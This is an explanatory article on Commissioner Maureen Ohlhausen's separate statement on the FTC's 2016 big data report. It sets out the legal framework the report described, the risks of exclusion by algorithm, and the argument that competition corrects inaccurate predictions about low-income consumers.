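# Maureen Ohlhausen's separate statement on the FTC's 2016 big data report

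## The 2016 report, the vote and the law behind it

On 6 January 2016 the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, issued a report on how companies' use of big data affects low-income and underserved people. Big data here means large, fast-growing and varied collections of consumer data that companies analyse to find patterns and make predictions. The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 4-0 to issue the report and that one of them, Maureen Ohlhausen, had written a separate statement. Her two-page statement is an appendix to the FTC's *Big Data* (2016) and begins "I support today's report". She added that policymakers reading the report should judge fears about inaccurate predictions in light of the fact that competition puts companies that make them at a disadvantage.

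The Commission has five seats. The president nominates members for seven-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and picks one as chair. Under the U.S. Code, no more than three members may belong to the same party. Only four seats were filled in January 2016. The FTC's *Commissioners, Chairwomen and Chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) lists three Democrats, Edith Ramirez (the chair), Julie Brill and Terrell McSweeny, and one Republican, Ohlhausen. Another Republican, Joshua Wright, had left in August 2015. Ohlhausen later led the agency from January 2017 to May 2018. In 2016 a president could dismiss commissioners only for cause, which gave them some independence from the White House. They have since lost that independence, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld, by 6-3, a president's firing of a commissioner without cause, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court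 cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The three Democrats had the votes to issue the report without Ohlhausen, and she was free to oppose it. She had done so in 2015, when the Commission adopted a policy statement on unfair methods of competition and the FTC recorded four votes in favour "and Commissioner Ohlhausen dissenting". A dissent accompanies a vote against a Commission action, while a separate statement is a commissioner's own published view and may accompany a vote in favour, as hers did on the big data report. The FTC's online library, *Commissioner Statements*, uses the two labels for different documents. Others use the term more loosely. The law-review study *Administrative Dissents* counts both concurrences and dissents as separate statements. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FTC Issues Long-Awaited “Big Data” Report*, called Ohlhausen's text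 a "separate concurring statement", which is about right.

Open dissent was also rarer at the FTC then than it later became. Kelley Drye's *Why Dissenting Statements by FTC Commissioners Matter* counts 34 dissenting statements in the five years before 2019 and 101 from 2019 to 2024. A 4-0 vote in 2016 was therefore unremarkable, and Ohlhausen's statement in the appendix is little evidence of conflict.

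### From a seminar to a report

The report grew out of two public events in 2014. On 19 March the FTC held a seminar on alternative scoring products, which use data outside the ordinary credit file to predict how a consumer will behave. On 15 September it held a day-long workshop in Washington, under the title that the report later took. Participants included retail and data-industry representatives, civil liberties lawyers, academics and an official from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law. The topics included the possibility that lenders might show "gold level" credit cards to high-income consumers and subprime cards to low-income ones. The FTC also received 65 public comments from private citizens, trade groups, privacy advocates, think tanks and academics.

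The commissioners described the report as a synthesis of these discussions and recent research. Many of its claims, both favourable and unfavourable, therefore rest on what panellists or commenters told the agency.

The FTC divided the life of big data into four phases: collection, compilation, analysis and use. Companies collect data through website cookies, loyalty programmes, phones and fitness trackers. Data brokers often do the compiling, merging records from unrelated sources into profiles of individuals. Some brokers hold billions of data elements, covering nearly every American consumer. Some analysis only summarises patterns, while predictive analytics estimates what a person will do from how similar people behaved. A retailer, for instance, can model what its past customers bought at different prices, compare a new visitor's searches, location and purchases with that model, and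 estimate how likely the visitor is to buy at each price. In the last phase, the company acts on the prediction, for example by showing an advertisement or refusing a loan.

The report covers only the use of big data, because the Commission had examined the earlier phases in a May 2014 report on data brokers. It discusses how companies use big data to help consumers and how they can avoid inadvertently harming them. It is limited to commercial uses of consumer data and to effects on low-income and underserved people. It largely leaves aside notice, choice and security, and includes little on whether companies should hold all this data in the first place.

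### The benefits on the list

All four commissioners endorsed the statement that big data "is undoubtedly improving the lives of underserved communities". They cited schools that had used it to find pupils for advanced classes whom teachers' recommendations alone would have missed, and to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. Hospitals had used it to predict readmissions and tailor treatment. IBM had worked with hospitals on a system to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer, which the Commission thought could benefit rural and low-income areas where specialists are scarce.

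The main example in credit was RiskView, a score from the data company LexisNexis for people whom lenders had previously been unable to score. Conventional scores depend on a record of past borrowing. RiskView uses public records such as bankruptcies and foreclosures, along with educational history, professional licences and property ownership. Someone who has never borrowed but has a nursing licence and owns a car might then look like a reasonable risk. The Commission took this example from a software trade association's comment and gave no figures for how many people had obtained credit through RiskView, so the example mainly shows how such a score could help.

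The employment example was Google, which recognised that its hiring process was producing a homogeneous workforce. Using analytics, the company traced part of the problem to an emphasis on university grades and "brainteaser" interview questions. It switched to structured questions about how a candidate would handle a given situation, which leave less room for an interviewer's biases. The Commission again offered no before-and-after numbers. The example is also slightly odd for a report about consumer data, since Google was studying its own hiring.

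The Commission listed risks alongside these benefits. Many involved the concern that a wrong or biased prediction could exclude someone.

### The law as the Commission described it in 2016

The legal part of the report relied mainly on three statutes, all of which the FTC enforces. Other agencies enforce most of the remaining equal opportunity laws, such as those on employment and housing.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs companies, such as credit bureaus, that compile and sell consumer reports. These reports contain information about a person that others use, or expect to use, in deciding whether that person gets credit, a job, insurance or housing. Sellers must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible, and must let people see their own information and correct errors. Buyers also have duties. For example, a lender that turns someone down or charges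 them more because of a report must notify that person.

The Act covers more than credit bureaus. Spokeo, an online data broker, merged data from social networks and hundreds of other sources into profiles that included people's hobbies, ethnicity and religion. It marketed the profiles to human resources departments, though its website carried a disclaimer that it was not a consumer reporting agency. Despite this disclaimer, Spokeo agreed in 2012 to pay $800,000 in civil penalties. The Act does not cover a company that judges its customers only on its own dealings with them.

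Predictive analytics is a harder case, which the Commission explained with a hypothetical. A lender asks an applicant for her zip code and details of her social media use and shopping. It removes her identity and sends the rest to an analytics firm, which returns a grade for people like her that the lender uses to decide on her loan. Although the grade does not name her, the Commission said it would likely treat it as a consumer report because the firm prepared it for a decision about a particular person. A general table of credit scores by zip code that a lender finds through a search engine and uses to set policy would likely not be a consumer report.

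FTC staff had taken a different position in a 2011 guide to the Act. They wrote that information is not a consumer report if it does not identify a specific consumer, even if a lender partly relies on it. In a footnote to the 2016 report, the Commission said it did not believe this was accurate. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, singled out the footnote as interesting, and it is probably the closest the report comes to a change of legal position.

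The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. One way to break it is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender may not refuse single applicants or offer them worse terms because they are single, even if the data correctly show that single people repay their loans less often than married people. Much of the argument over big data concerns inaccurate predictions, but this rule also applies to accurate ones.

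The other route, disparate impact, concerns rules that look neutral. A lender that decides by zip code may disadvantage ethnic groups concentrated in particular zip codes, even though its rule never mentions ethnicity. The lender can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory method would reasonably meet the same need. The FTC had settled two mortgage cases on this theory, after complaints in 2008 and 2009. In both, it alleged that loan officers charged minority applicants more than non-Latino white applicants and that no legitimate difference in risk explained the gap.

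A lender is unlikely to violate ECOA merely by aiming an advertisement at one community, if anyone may apply and the lending that follows does not discriminate. The Commission raised the case of a single woman who would qualify for a prime credit card but, because of big data analytics, sees advertisements only for a subprime card with a higher interest rate. It gave no firm answer on whether this would violate ECOA and told companies only to be careful.

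Part of this account is now out of date. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements ECOA, to remove the provisions that supported disparate-impact liability, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 public comments and said most of them opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the statute.

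The third statute, the FTC Act, is the broadest because its Section 5 prohibits deceptive and unfair practices by most companies in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC had accused CompuCredit, a credit card marketer, of failing to tell customers that it would cut their credit lines if they used the card for things like marriage counselling or pawn shops.

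A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. In its case against Sequoia One, the FTC alleged that the company sold payday loan applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers to firms that were not lenders, one of which took millions of dollars from their accounts. That case is easy to judge under the test. A scoring model that helps some borrowers and hurts others would be much harder, because the last condition requires weighing the injury against the benefits, and the Commission did not try to do this. The law firm BakerHostetler wrote that industry could take comfort in how little the report used the unfairness power.

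### Guidance, and four questions

The report made no rule and proposed no new law. The workshop's organisers had asked whether there were gaps in the legal framework. The FTC conceded that the laws it discussed "do not address every potential misuse", and then wrote that the report was "not intended to identify legal or policy gaps". What companies got was a checklist for complying with existing statutes, and four broader questions that the Commission drew from research:

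1. How representative is your data set? Boston collected reports of potholes through a smartphone app, and the team realised that poorer residents were less likely to carry smartphones. They gave the app to city workers who covered every neighbourhood.
2. Does your data model account for biases? A hospital built a model of good medical school applicants from earlier admissions, and the model reproduced the prejudices in those decisions.
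3. How accurate are your predictions? Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from search terms. It seemed to work at first and later went badly wrong, possibly because news stories about flu also make people search.
4. Does your reliance on big data raise ethical or fairness concerns? One company found that employees who live near their jobs stay longer. Another left that factor out of its hiring algorithm, because neighbourhoods differ in racial composition.

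Companies have no legal duty to answer these questions, though the Commission promised to bring cases where big data practices violated the statutes it already enforced.

The vote was unanimous, but Ohlhausen differed somewhat from the rest of the Commission on the question about accuracy. The Commission observed that an error does little harm when a buyer of diapers gets an unwanted advertisement for baby formula, but could do great harm when credit or housing depends on the prediction. A footnote to that passage records Ohlhausen's view that nobody can properly assess such risks without looking at the competitive process around them.

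## Ramirez's case: people excluded by error and inference

Ramirez had set out her worry about mistaken predictions more than two years before the Commission voted. In *The Privacy Challenges of Big Data*, delivered at a technology policy forum in Aspen, Colorado, on 19 August 2013, Ramirez (2013) described five hazards. Four were mostly about gathering and holding data: companies collect more than they need, give people little real choice, lose data to thieves and build detailed profiles out of sight. The fifth, which she called "data determinism", was judging people by inferences and correlations that may be unwarranted, instead of by concrete facts.

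### Data determinism

A company cannot know what an applicant will do, so it assumes she will behave as similar people have. Ramirez was concerned that someone could look like a poor credit or insurance risk, or an unsuitable candidate for a job or school, because of a pattern in other people's records.

She granted that the method may make sense for the company. With enough customers, a sound algorithm will give the right answer most of the time, and the company may be able to tolerate one wrong answer in ten, or in a hundred. She offered these figures as illustrations and cited no measurement. A lender that used such a model on 100,000 applicants and got one in ten wrong would misjudge 10,000 people and could still make a good profit.

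Each of those 10,000 people gets only one decision, and it is wrong. A lender that turns away a good borrower loses some interest income, but the borrower may lose the chance to buy a house. Ramirez said the decision may feel to that person like "arbitrariness-by-algorithm". Her argument's greatest strength is probably that it applies even to a model that is right on average and profitable to use. A company that is happy with its overall results may have little reason to look for the people it misjudged.

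Those people may also never find out what happened. In Aspen, Ramirez made this point mainly about data brokers, whose practices are invisible to the people in their databases. In the 2016 report, the FTC applied it to predictions, warning that people might never know why a company turned them down or be able to correct the information it used.

Ramirez's contrast between facts and inferences is less sharp than it sounds, because a conventional credit score is also an inference. As the FTC explained, lenders compare an applicant's late payments with the records of earlier borrowers who paid late. The newer products use different data, such as zip codes and shopping history, which have no obvious connection with whether the applicant repays. A late payment is at least something she did with a debt, so the complaint about data determinism is more convincing when applied to zip codes than to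 late payments.

Ramirez said that human decision-makers also err, because of incomplete information, poor tools or irrational bias, and that data-driven analytics "may be an important step forward". But she thought automated decisions were inherently imperfect and so needed transparency, "meaningful oversight" and procedures for correcting decisions about people whom a correlation had wrongly categorised. At the very least, she said, companies had to make sure that their algorithms were not accidentally sorting people by race, ethnic background, gender or sexual orientation. She wanted companies to ask, while designing a product, whether their analysis was good enough to draw correlations with reasonable confidence. She also renewed the agency's call for Congress to pass a general privacy law.

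Correction is probably the hardest of these remedies to deliver. Ramirez noted that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, where it applies, already gives people the right to see and correct their information. But an unwarranted inference can rest on accurate data. If a lender rejects someone because she shops at a store popular with late payers, she has no error to correct. She also cannot prove the prediction wrong by repaying, because she never gets the loan. Ramirez did not explain how a company would find the people it had wrongly categorised.

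By January 2016 Ramirez's emphasis had shifted somewhat. In the FTC press release on the report, she called the potential benefits to consumers "significant" and said businesses must ensure that their use of big data does not lead to "harmful exclusion or discrimination". Her Aspen speech was about anyone an algorithm might misjudge, while the report focuses on low-income and underserved people. The report also leaves aside data collection, which she had argued in Aspen should be limited because nobody can misuse information that nobody collected.

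### How a model comes to exclude people

Ramirez said little in Aspen about why correlations go wrong. The Commission addressed this in 2016, describing several ways a model can end up excluding people.

One problem is that some people are missing from the data. Boston's pothole app, Street Bump, used the GPS and other features of residents' phones to report road conditions. If the city had kept relying on those reports, the FTC wrote, it might have unintentionally skewed road services towards higher-income neighbourhoods. The team noticed the gap and corrected it.

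The Commission's other example was Hurricane Sandy, which generated more than twenty million tweets between 27 October and 1 November 2012. The largest number came from Manhattan. Very few came from harder-hit places such as Coney Island and Rockaway, where fewer people had smartphones or used Twitter, and where blackouts drained phone batteries. Anyone who sent help where the most tweets came from could have missed the people who needed it most, though the Commission named nobody who made this mistake. It added that more data does not necessarily remove a bias.

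A model can also reproduce prejudice in the decisions its designers feed into it. The hospital model that repeated old biases in medical school admissions is a documented but old case. The Commission cited a 1988 article in the *British Medical Journal* for it.

Bias can also come from the public, and the main evidence for this is a study of online advertising. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013), at Harvard, searched Google.com and Reuters.com for 2,184 full names with first names that parents had given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies. Many searches brought up advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a company selling public records. Some were neutral ("Looking for Trevon Jones?") and others hinted at a criminal past ("Trevon Jones, Arrested?"). On Reuters.com, which showed more of these advertisements, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's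 advertisements for black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names, which made it 25% more likely, in relative terms, for black-identifying names.

The gap was much wider for some names. On one site, the arrest wording appeared in 81 to 86% of searches for DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, against 23 to 29% for names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. One exception was Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, for which the wording appeared 81% of the time on one site and every time on the other. The wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record under that name. Sweeney found that her own name produced the arrest version, although the company had no such record for it.

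The cause is much less certain than the pattern. An advertiser can give Google several versions of an advertisement, and Google's system gradually favours the version that gets more clicks. If people clicked on the arrest version more often after searching for a black-identifying name, the system would show it more often to anyone who searched for such names. Sweeney could not establish that this had happened. Instant Checkmate told her that it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. The FTC acknowledged that the cause was beyond the scope of her research, and wrote only that such algorithms "may" learn in this way. Sweeney also did not measure whether anyone lost a job or a home because of an advertisement.

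A model with representative and unbiased data can still fail if it relies on a correlation that nobody understands. Google's team built Google Flu Trends by analysing the top fifty million search terms for signs of local outbreaks, but its estimates later went badly wrong. The Commission quoted the journalist Tim Harford, who wrote that a "theory-free analysis of mere correlations is inevitably fragile" because nobody can tell what might end a correlation without knowing what produces it. The failure is well documented, but it is not an example of people being excluded, since the system only forecast an illness.

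The rent example from the Commission's workshop is closer to the concerns of the report. Some lenders use rent payments to judge people who have no borrowing history, which can widen access to credit. But tenants have the right to withhold rent from a landlord who provides no heat, and in a simple payment history a tenant who does so may look like one who cannot pay. The warning is sensible, but the Commission had no figures on how often lenders make this mistake.

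Ramirez conceded that human decision-makers can also work from skewed samples, old prejudices and bad theories. Some commenters told the Commission that the problem could still be worse with big data, because the same error may spread more widely and a company may find it harder to trace the source of a discriminatory effect.

### The evidence for the listed risks

The Commission listed seven ways in which particular uses of big data might hurt people, and the support for them is very uneven.

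The FTC's 2016 report could cite a real company, the credit card marketer CompuCredit, to illustrate the risk that people lose opportunities because of what others did. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), CompuCredit offered people with below-prime credit ratings a card with a limit of up to $3,250, which led to more than four million accounts. It then used a "behavioral" scoring model to review how customers used the card. Customers could lose part of their credit line for paying marriage counsellors, tire repair shops, bars, pool halls, pawnshops or massage parlours, or for taking the cash advances that CompuCredit itself had advertised. In some instances, the company cut customers' limits below what they already owed and then charged them for being over the limit.

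This is very close to what Ramirez meant by data determinism. The only apparent reason to treat a tire repair as a sign of credit risk is that other people who paid for one had repaid their debts poorly, and the FTC wrote in 2016 that CompuCredit had relied on that sort of experience with other customers. Better rights to correct a credit file would probably not have helped, because the company was judging people on accurate records of how they had used its own card.

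But the lawsuit was about CompuCredit's failure to disclose the model. The FTC did not allege that the scores were inaccurate, nor did it count the customers who lost credit because of them. The FTC (2008) estimated that the settlement would produce more than $114 million in credits to customers, but these came from reversing fees. The case also covered a card on which fees used up as much as $185 of a $300 limit, so the total does not measure the harm from scoring. CompuCredit admitted no violation, and the terms the FTC announced did not ban behavioural scoring. In 2016, the FTC acknowledged that such a model might reduce the cost of credit for some people, while creditworthy customers paid more or went without.

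The Commission's second enforcement case, against the data broker LeapLab, illustrated the risk that dishonest companies use big data to find vulnerable people. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, dated December 2014, described LeapLab's trade in payday loan applications, most of which contained Social Security and bank account numbers. LeapLab sold about 5% of the applications to online lenders for roughly $10 to $150 each, and the rest to non-lenders for about 50 cents each. One of the non-lenders, Ideal Financial, used LeapLab's data to take at least $4.12 million from people's bank accounts without permission. LeapLab's chief executive confronted its founder about this in April 2012 and resigned within weeks, but the sales continued until October.

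The main defendants later accepted a ban on selling sensitive personal information, and the FTC suspended a $5.7 million judgment because they could not pay it. The court also entered a $4.1 million default judgment against the remaining defendant. The injury is far better documented than in CompuCredit but has little to do with prediction. People short of money had identified themselves by applying for payday loans, so LeapLab did not need a model to find them. The victims lost money to theft, and nobody had misjudged or excluded them.

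The FTC relied largely on journalists for evidence of the risk that poorer communities would face higher prices. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in 2012 found online companies charging different prices in different zip codes for standard office products. In 2015 ProPublica reported that areas with many Asian residents often faced higher prices for an online SAT tutoring course. The Commission wrote that if such pricing meant that people in poorer neighbourhoods paid more, because fewer shops there compete with online sellers, they would miss some of the benefit of online shopping. A footnote cited a 2015 White House report, which argued that variable pricing in competitive markets should help disadvantaged groups if they are more sensitive to price than the average consumer, but warned that these groups may face less competitive markets, where variable pricing could penalise them.

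Academic research supported the concern about exposing sensitive information. In one study, researchers combined Facebook "Likes" with limited survey data and correctly predicted male users' sexual orientation 88% of the time, users' ethnic origin 95%, and whether they were Democrats or Republicans 85%. This is good evidence that companies could make such inferences, but the study did not address whether any company had used them against someone.

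The Commission also warned that big data could supply new justifications for exclusion. It cited an analysis that found that job applicants who had installed their own web browser performed better and changed jobs less often than those who used the one that came with their computer. The Commission imagined an employer rejecting people because of this correlation.

Two of the risks rested on argument alone. Workshop participants feared that targeted advertising would keep better financial offers from low-income people who qualified for them. Some researchers argued that declining to share data does little to protect people, because a company can infer things about them from the data of similar people who agreed.

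The Commission's most detailed example of someone excluded by a prediction comes later in the report and is hypothetical. Suppose that people who don't use social media are 30% more likely to be identity thieves. A fraud detection tool flags them as "risky", and a wireless company that uses the tool asks them for extra documents before giving them a phone contract. People without the documents don't get a phone and may never know why.

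The example is more troubling than the Commission made it sound. If 10 in 10,000 ordinary applicants were identity thieves, a group 30% more likely to be thieves would contain 13 in 10,000. Although the correlation would be real, 9,987 of every 10,000 people the tool flagged would be innocent. But this is the sort of harm that Ohlhausen called hypothetical, and the Commission did not name a wireless company that had done it.

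## Ohlhausen's case: competition punishes inaccurate predictions

In her statement in the FTC's 2016 report, Ohlhausen wrote that concerns about inaccurate data "are certainly legitimate". Her two examples, both from the report, were companies wrongly turning people away and lenders never advertising better loans to poorer people. But she argued that competition punishes companies that misjudge their customers.

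### The argument, step by step

Ohlhausen's argument starts from the claim that businesses have strong incentives to seek accurate information about consumers, "whatever the tool", and that they use big data specifically to become more accurate. A lender, for instance, loses money on every borrower it wrongly approves.

Ohlhausen then wrote that if one company draws the wrong conclusion about people and misses an opportunity, "competitors with better analysis will strive to fill the gap". In support, she cited the Commission's "competition expertise" and, in a footnote, the example of a baseball team.

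Oakland, the baseball team in Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, used statistics to find good players whom other clubs undervalued. Ohlhausen quoted Lewis's remark that this freed players from "unthinking prejudice rooted in baseball's traditions". She wrote that every club is under constant pressure to predict players' quality better, and that companies using big data face similar pressure. The comparison is apt in that better analysis did help people whom conventional judgement had shut out. It fits lending less well, because a rival club can look for misjudged players in the public record of their games, but a refused loan applicant has no such record.

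Ohlhausen concluded from these premises that, where companies misunderstand poor consumers, big data and a competitive market "may well resolve these misunderstandings rather than perpetuate them". The claim is hedged and depends on the market being competitive. She applied it to advertising, arguing that if a lender fails to show its best offers to people who qualify, a competitor with a better algorithm has a business opportunity. She pointed to an October 2015 FTC workshop on lead generation, the business of finding potential customers for lenders and other companies, which had shown that lenders spend heavily to reach borrowers. This spending is decent evidence that lenders want customers, but it doesn't show that the customers get good offers, since payday lenders also paid for LeapLab's applications.

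Ohlhausen ended by warning that if policymakers give "undue credence to hypothetical harms", they risk distracting themselves from genuine harms and discouraging tools that could help disadvantaged people. She did not accuse her colleagues of having done this, and she wrote that their report "enriches the conversation about big data". She also did not call the feared harms imaginary. She hoped that others would "test hypothetical harms with economic reasoning and empirical evidence", and her own claim that competition punishes inaccurate predictions needs to be tested in the same way.

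### When the prediction is too accurate

Most of the statement concerns inaccurate predictions. In her first footnote, Ohlhausen briefly addressed the opposite fear, that companies will understand consumers too well and use that knowledge against them. She thought market forces would limit many of these harms too, but conceded that others "could actually undermine market forces".

Her example, in a footnote, was "sucker lists" of people who are especially vulnerable to scams. This is a substantial concession, because competition does little to prevent such uses. Fraudsters also profit from accuracy, and a rival with a better algorithm would only find more victims. Ohlhausen pointed instead to existing statutes, and wrote that the report did a good job of explaining how they apply.

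### Why better sorting might help poor borrowers

Ohlhausen wrote that there was strong theoretical and empirical evidence that low-income households stand to gain more than the wealthy from many uses of big data. She cited a working paper by James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University, *Separation, Pooling, and Predictive Privacy Harms From Big Data* (2015). Cooper later published a version in a law journal as *Separation Anxiety* (2017). That version appeared more than a year after her statement and discusses the FTC's report, but it has the same central ideas as the working paper.

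Pooling means treating different risks alike because nobody can tell them apart, and separation means telling them apart. Cooper gave the example of a car insurer that cannot see driving records. It has to charge everyone a price based on the average risk, so careful drivers subsidise reckless ones. Some careful drivers find the price too high and leave, which raises the average risk of those who remain. This process, which economists call adverse selection, continues until only the riskiest drivers are left.

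Ohlhausen explained in a footnote why this matters more for the poor. Lenders don't need big data to find creditworthy people with high incomes, since nearly all high earners have credit files and most are fairly safe risks. Lower-income groups contain both good and bad risks, and many of their members have no credit file or one too thin for a conventional score. A lender that cannot tell these people apart may treat a reliable borrower as no better than the group's average, and more data could help it identify that borrower.

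Cooper supported this with several studies. In one, Einav, Jenkins and Levin studied a used-car dealer whose customers earned $28,000 a year on average and had default rates above 60%. At first the dealer offered a single interest rate and capped the size of its loans. Once it began using credit scores, it lent more to lower-risk borrowers, reduced defaults and increased its profits. This is good evidence that sorting can help some people within a poor population, although the dealer used credit scores, which Cooper regarded as a precursor of big data.

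A 2012 study that he cited is more relevant to the thin-file problem. It estimated that adding utility and mobile phone payments to credit files would raise acceptance rates by 20% for lower-income people and 5% for the highest-income group. These figures are forecasts of what lenders would do, based on changes in credit scores.

Cooper made a similar argument about jobs. Employers often ask for a degree as a sign that an applicant will be productive, even when the work doesn't require one. If employers could predict performance from other data, people who cannot afford college might have a better chance of being hired.

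### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people without credit files apply to a lender for loans of the same size. Of these, 800 would repay, and the lender would make $150 on each. The other 200 would default and cost it $700 each. The lender then gets a model that correctly identifies 80% of the people who would repay and 80% of those who would default.

| Who gets a loan | Would repay | Would default | Lender's result |
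|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 800 | 200 | $20,000 loss |
| The 680 whom the model approves | 640 | 40 | $68,000 profit |
| The 320 whom the model refuses | 160 | 160 | $88,000 loss |

Without the model, the lender loses money if it lends to everyone, so it lends to no one. It could raise its charge to $175 on each repaid loan and break even, provided that the same people still applied. But the higher price could again cause adverse selection, and if it drove away just 50 of the good borrowers, the lender would lose $8,750.

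With the model, 640 good borrowers get loans they could not get before, and the lender needs no motive except profit. So far the example supports Ohlhausen's case, even though the model makes many mistakes.

The model still refuses 160 good borrowers, along with 160 bad ones. A rival that lent to all 320 would lose $88,000, so it needs better data to serve the good borrowers at a profit. If it used a second model that was also right 80% of the time, it would approve 128 good borrowers and 32 bad ones and lose $3,200, even if the second model's mistakes were unrelated to the first's. If the second model were right 85% of the time, the rival would make $3,600, but 24 good borrowers would still go without loans. A rival that bought similar data from the same brokers would probably do worse, because its model would repeat many of the first lender's mistakes.

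Ohlhausen's premise that accuracy is profitable also needs qualifying. With these numbers, a lender does better to refuse four good borrowers, giving up $600, than to accept one bad one and lose $700. It therefore has a strong incentive to avoid accepting bad borrowers, but a weaker one to avoid refusing good ones.

### When Cooper would restrict the use of data

Ohlhausen also recommended Cooper's framework for deciding when to presume in favor of a use of big data and when to presume against it. In the 2017 version, Cooper distinguishes two reasons people value privacy. Its intrinsic value is what people gain from keeping a fact to themselves or from not being watched. Its strategic value is what they gain by hiding something relevant to a deal, as when a borrower doesn't mention that he is about to quit his job. Cooper gives strategic privacy no weight because it helps bad risks at the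 expense of good ones and makes the market work worse.

In his model, a good risk benefits from a company's ability to identify her only if

(x* − x̄) − t > P

Here x* is the value of the terms she gets when the company knows her type, and x̄ is the value of the terms everyone gets when it doesn't. The company may also learn how much she is willing to pay and use this to take an amount t from her. P is the intrinsic value she places on privacy. A bad risk always loses from being identified, because her x* is lower than x̄. So the gains Cooper describes go to poor people who are good risks, while other poor people may get worse terms or no loan.

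Cooper would presume in favour of using data when people differ widely on a trait, sorting them would greatly reduce adverse selection, and the trait is not sensitive. His examples are driving records in car insurance and new kinds of credit scoring. He would presume against using data when people differ little, sorting brings little gain, and the information is highly sensitive, as with an algorithm that predicts a rare and untreatable genetic disorder. He would also restrict sucker lists, which create no value, and suggests the FTC could use its power over unfair practices against them.

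Some cases fall in between, where people disagree about how sensitive the information is. The retailer Target used shopping habits to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them discounts. Cooper would have Target disclose the practice and let customers opt out, but would not ban it. He would rely on antidiscrimination law for traits such as race, which society has decided companies may not use to sort people.

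Cooper's work gives Ohlhausen good support on the gains from accurate sorting, but not much on whether rivals will serve people whom a predictive model misjudges. His own model assumes that a company can pay to discover a person's true type, so it includes no misjudged applicants. He was mainly answering scholars who feared that big data would reveal too much. In a footnote, he wrote that competition is likely to correct errors, and cited the FTC's report.

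### The same view in 2014 and 2015

Ohlhausen was already sceptical of inflated claims about big data, both favourable and unfavourable. In her April 2014 speech *The Power of Data*, she warned that a researcher who tests 100 correlations in one data set can expect about five to look significant by chance. She also suggested that the Fair Credit Reporting Act might be a model for restricting the most worrying uses, subject to a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

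That August she sent the Commerce Department comments titled *Big Data, Consumer Privacy, and the Consumer Bill of Rights* (2014). She asked policymakers to approach big data with "regulatory humility" and to identify substantial consumer harm before acting. She feared they might otherwise shut down whole industries before those industries could develop. But she called fairness and discrimination "important and worth studying carefully", and she supported the FTC's recommendation that Congress consider requiring data brokers to give people more transparency and control.

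She explained regulatory humility more fully in October 2015, in *The Procrustean Problem of Prescriptive Regulation*. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, she argued that knowledge about an industry is scattered among the people who work in it, that much of it is practical skill they could not write down, and that whatever a regulator collects soon goes out of date. She therefore preferred case-by-case enforcement to detailed rules for a whole industry. The same limits on knowledge make it hard to forecast what rivals will do, so she was right to hedge her 2016 conclusion with "may well".

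The closest precedent for the big data statement is from January 2015, when the Commission issued a staff report on the Internet of Things (everyday devices that connect to the internet). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New FTC Report on IoT Maintains Need for Baseline* (2015), Ohlhausen supported the report's release and praised several of its recommendations. But she opposed its call for a general privacy law because she did not see what current harms the law would address that the FTC could not already.

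She also objected to the advice that companies limit the data they keep, which Ramirez had favoured in Aspen. In a passage quoted by the policy group TechFreedom, Ohlhausen complained that the report "encourages companies to delete valuable data – primarily to avoid hypothetical future harms", without examining costs or benefits. Joshua Wright went further and voted against the report. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright* (2015), he objected that the report recommended practices and legislation without analysis showing that they would probably make consumers better off. Ohlhausen's 2016 statement was milder than either objection, since she opposed no particular recommendation.

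### Looking for evidence of injury as acting chair

As acting chair from 2017, Ohlhausen kept her general faith in competition, with some qualification. In a September 2017 speech, *Antitrust Enforcement in the Digital Age*, she acknowledged that network effects, which make a service more attractive as more people use it, can make it harder for new companies to compete. This matters for her 2016 argument, which relies on competitors being able to enter the market. The FTC had just sued to block a merger between the fantasy sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel, partly because it thought a new competitor was unlikely to succeed.

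A week later, in *Painting the Privacy Landscape* (2017), she reviewed the FTC's privacy and data security cases and found five types of injury: deception, financial loss, danger to health or safety, unwarranted intrusion and damage to reputation. Her list did not include being refused a loan because of a wrong prediction, although she said the list was not exhaustive.

She also announced a workshop on such injuries, which the FTC held on 12 December. In her opening speech, *Remarks at the FTC Informational Injury Workshop* (2017), Ohlhausen said that government does the most good when it deals with actual or likely substantial injury and does not spend resources on "trivial or purely hypothetical injuries". She wanted the workshop to identify types of injury, explore ways to measure them and examine how people and companies weigh the risks of sharing data against the benefits.

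Cooper sat on one of the panels. According to the FTC (2017) transcript, the moderators described a pharmacy that tracks its shoppers and a marketing company that eventually reveals that a shopper, Carl, has bought an HIV test. His insurer then raises his rates and his employer fires him. The panellists had to raise their hands when they thought someone had suffered an injury. Michelle De Mooy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised hers as soon as the pharmacy began tracking shoppers. Cooper did not count the insurer's decision as a privacy harm, because acting on true information reduces adverse selection. He asked the audience to assume that the information was true, and acknowledged that inaccuracy might matter.

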